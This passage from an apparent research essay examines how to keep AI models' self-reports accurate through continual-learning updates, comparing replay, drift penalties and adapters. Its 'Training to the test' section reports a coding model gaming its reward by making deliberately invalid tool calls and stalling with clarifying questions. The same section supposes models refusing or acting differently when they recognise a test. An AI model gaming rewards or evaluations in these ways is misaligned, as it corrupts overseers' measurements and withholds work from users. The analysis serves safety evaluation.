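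The control shows whether the new checkpoint's predictions are still specific to it. For example, the prediction about itself might be right and the generic one wrong on 90 prompts, with the reverse on 50. If the two were equally good, these 140 prompts should split about evenly, with 70 each and a standard deviation of about 6. Since 90 is more than three standard deviations above 70, the model would still have some advantage in predicting itself. Without that advantage, the developer would be teaching self-knowledge almost from scratch. The McNemar test, which Guo and colleagues used to test significance, is based on this comparison.

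After retraining, the developer tests the model on 4,000 new prompts. Its answers differ from the old checkpoint's on 410 of them, and it correctly predicts its own answer on 234 of those 410, or 57%. But the retraining itself changed the first word of the model's answer on 120 of the 4,000 prompts, or 3%. Even if the model described its earlier behaviour on all 120, its accuracy over the 4,000 prompts would fall by at most 3 points, so the developer can reasonably stop retraining. If the retraining had changed 20% of the answers, another round would be necessary.

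The testing takes little compute when the answers are short. The first set needs seven runs per prompt: two for each checkpoint's answers, one for each checkpoint's predictions, and one for the control. At 500 tokens per run, that comes to 14 million tokens, compared with the billions that Cursor collects for each checkpoint.

### Why the usual measure of forgetting misleads

Continual learning has its own literature on how to keep old abilities, but its standard scores assume that the right answers never change. *Latent-LoRA* is one example. *Latent-LoRA* (2026) proposes small adapters for learning one task after another, and uses average performance as one of its scores:

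AP = (1/T) × Σⱼ a(T, j)

T is the number of tasks, and a(i, j) is the model's score on task j after it has trained on task i. An accompanying measure, forgetting, is based on how far the model's scores on earlier tasks have dropped.

Suppose self-prediction is one of the earlier tasks, the model scores 60% on a stored test, and a later update changes its answers to 10% of the prompts. If the model's self-predictions follow the new behaviour, they no longer match the stored labels on those prompts, and the score falls to 54%. The measure then shows 6 points of forgetting, although the model has forgotten nothing. If the self-predictions still describe the old behaviour, the score stays at 60% and the measure shows no forgetting. A developer who used this measure to choose between training methods would pick the one that leaves self-reports out of date. Rerunning the prompts after each update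 and replacing the stored labels fixes this.

### Replaying self-report examples

*From Weights to Features* (2026) sorts methods for preventing forgetting into three families: replaying old data, giving each task its own parameters, and penalising harmful changes to shared ones. Replay is often the most practical for language models, according to *MSSR* (2026), because it only changes the training data and combines easily with LoRA adapters. Penalties on individual weights require estimating how much each of billions of weights matters, and separate parameters complicate deployment.

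Replay can work very well on small problems. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a model with 2 million parameters learned to add, reverse, sort and do modular addition on three-digit numbers, one task after another. It forgot none of the earlier tasks when training also included examples of them that it had generated itself.

Self-predictions suit replay because running a prompt on the model produces its correct label. A developer can keep the prompts, discard the old answers and label the prompts again after each update. Outdated labels may still work for a while, since Guo and colleagues found in one test that about 70% of labels had to be right. If each update made 3% of the remaining correct labels wrong, about 72% would still be right after 11 updates and 69% after 12. The 70% threshold isn't general, so this is only a rough guide to how often to refresh the labels.

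In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) adjust how much old data a model replays according to how much it forgets while training on a new domain. Their method replays more data from the sources the model is forgetting and increases the total when forgetting appears. It matched or beat fixed mixtures tuned beforehand. The method resembles the test-and-retrain cycle, but it monitors the model continuously instead of testing it at each update. If used on self-reports with old labels, however, it would count every change in behaviour as forgetting and replay the outdated labels more often. It would need fresh labels to distinguish changed behaviour from forgetting.

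Replay also requires storing old data, which can raise privacy risks in regulated industries (*Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models*, 2026). These risks matter less for self-reports, since a developer can write the prompts from scratch.

### Holding behaviour near a reference

Another way to keep an ability is to penalise drift from an earlier checkpoint. In language-modelling tests in *Forgetting in Language Models*, this caused less forgetting than plain fine-tuning or LoRA adapters, whether the penalty was applied to real old text or text the model had generated. Ordinary training on the same text did only slightly worse. The best evidence for self-reports is that Guo and colleagues' main model gave explanations that matched its current behaviour only when training included a penalty of this kind.

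The penalty should cover only ordinary prompts, preferably only those that the update isn't meant to change. If it covers questions about the model itself, it will hold the self-reports close to the old checkpoint's, which describe the old behaviour. OpenAI wanted GPT-6 Luna to write shorter and less flattering answers, so a penalty on all its conversations would have worked against the update. A penalty on factual and health questions might have limited the losses there.

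A strong penalty can also stop a model from learning the new task at all, a failure that *From Weights to Features* calls intransigence. The learning rate raises a similar conflict. *Forgetting in Language Models* used a small rate of 0.00001 to limit forgetting. But in Guo and colleagues' study, explanations favoured current behaviour more strongly as the learning rate rose, and didn't favour it at the lowest rate. The two studies used different models and data, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a developer who uses a low learning rate to protect old abilities may weaken the link between a model's behaviour and its reports.

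### Keeping the ability in a separate adapter

A developer could instead put the reporting skill in its own LoRA adapter and attach it only when someone asks the model about itself. Later updates wouldn't change the adapter's weights, so they couldn't overwrite the skill. Shenoy and colleagues note that a trained introspection adapter can evaluate new versions quickly. But as updates accumulate, the model differs more from the one the adapter was trained on, and nobody has measured how much it can change before the adapter stops working. False reports would also remain a problem.

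Some systems store updates in adapters. The system in *Unleashing the Potential of Large Language Models* learns from Wikipedia revisions, news and StackExchange posts by training one adapter per day. It picks a few adapters for each query, and also replays recent, novel or difficult examples because models that rely on adapters alone can still forget. Combining adapters with replay improved scores on both new and old knowledge by three to four points.

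This design could make self-reports less reliable. The system chooses adapters according to the query, so "Would you refuse this request?" might activate different adapters from the request itself. The self-report would then come from a different combination of weights than the behaviour. Methods such as O-LoRA, which trains each new task in directions orthogonal to those of earlier tasks, carry a similar risk. Separating tasks helps protect earlier skills, but it could also prevent a self-report from changing when the behaviour does.

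No study has compared the three approaches on self-reports. Replay with fresh labels, combined with a mild penalty on ordinary answers, looks most promising because Guo and colleagues' successful runs mixed explanation examples with a penalty. A separate adapter seems better suited to occasional audits, where a developer can check each report before acting on it.

### What reports add to measurement

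To score the model's self-reports, the developer has to measure its behaviour, so for the prompts in the test there is no need to ask the model about it. A critic could say that this defeats the purpose of the cycle.

Supporters can reply that a developer could check self-reports on prompts that are easy to test, then rely on them where testing is impractical. Blandfort and Pawar accept that evaluations cover only a small fraction of the settings a deployed model may encounter, and that long tasks involving tools or several people take a lot of work to set up.

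Yet their results give that plan little support. The average measured behaviour of other models correlated at 0.53 with a model's rates, compared with 0.24 for models' predictions of their own rates from the exact questions. Where developers can't test a model directly, Blandfort and Pawar recommend measuring a similar one or asking about AI agents in general. For an updated model, the most similar model is usually its previous version. In the invented round, a developer who assumed that nothing had changed would have been right on 90% of the prompts, so self-reports are useful only if they help to find the other 10%.

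Measuring behaviour is also less reliable than the critic assumes. Blandfort and Pawar had a program invent scenarios similar to those in each evaluation, then ran the models on them. The rates of each behaviour in these scenarios had a correlation of only 0.14 with the rates in the real evaluations, and 0.11 when the program saw the real questions first. The exception was an evaluation of harmful behaviour by AI agents, such as blackmail, where the correlation was 0.56. Running a model on situations that resemble the important ones can therefore mislead a developer as badly as asking the model what it would do.

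Self-reports might be most useful for deciding what to measure next. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations could provide a low-compute way to monitor unintended changes during training. If a report only prompts a check, a false report wastes some time but does no other harm. Predicting a one-word answer takes about as much compute as producing it. The savings would be much larger for a day-long task, but the evidence that models can predict the outcomes of such tasks is much weaker.

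Some users only need an accurate description of a model, wherever it comes from. Blandfort and Pawar point out that a system able to look up its own behavioural record could provide that description without introspection. A developer could update the record after each round of tests without changing the model's weights.

### Training to the test

Retraining may also teach a model to pass the test without improving its self-reports elsewhere. Models that learned to predict their own rates on one kind of question did not consistently do better on others. Test scores become less reliable still when a model must meet a set limit and the developer can keep retraining it. If a developer retrains ten times and keeps the version with the highest score, that score will be about 4 points too high on average, assuming all ten versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2.5 points.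 The final version therefore needs a test set that was not used to choose it.

Rewarding accurate reports would add another risk, because models learn to exploit loopholes in rewards. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the negative reward. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. This would have sharply reduced how often it edited code if the team hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

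Self-reports would offer similar loopholes. If the scoring skips refusals and vague answers, a model can refuse whenever its prediction is likely to be wrong. A model can also change its behaviour to make a prediction come true, for example by giving the same easily predicted answer to many prompts. Counting refusals as errors closes the first loophole, and penalising changes to ordinary answers limits the second. Training on labelled examples instead of rewards avoids some of the pressure to exploit these loopholes, but it requires new labels.

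A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, so that its reports match its behaviour in the test but not in ordinary use. Blandfort and Pawar say that their controls can't detect this. Drawing the prompts from real conversations, with users' permission, would make a test harder to recognise.

### Moving the behaviour again

Each round of retraining changes the model that the reports describe. Step 6 of the cycle measures how serious this fixed-point problem is for a given model. If the second change is as small as the 3% in the invented round, the problem is minor.

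Retraining a model's self-knowledge changes the model, so safety tests run beforehand may no longer apply. The update to GPT-6 Luna concerned tone and length, but the new version also did worse on health questions. Rivera and Africa's training on planted concepts made one model far more willing to comply with harmful requests. Self-report training may have no such side effects, but the developer can't know without running the safety tests again, so the retraining has to come before the final tests.

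Cursor's regression tests already run after every weight update, so it could add self-report examples to its regular training instead of creating a separate stage. It would still have to decide how often to test the self-reports. With several releases a day and few answers changing in each, Cursor might be able to interpret only one test a day against the last approved checkpoint. A model's account of itself could then be a day out of date.
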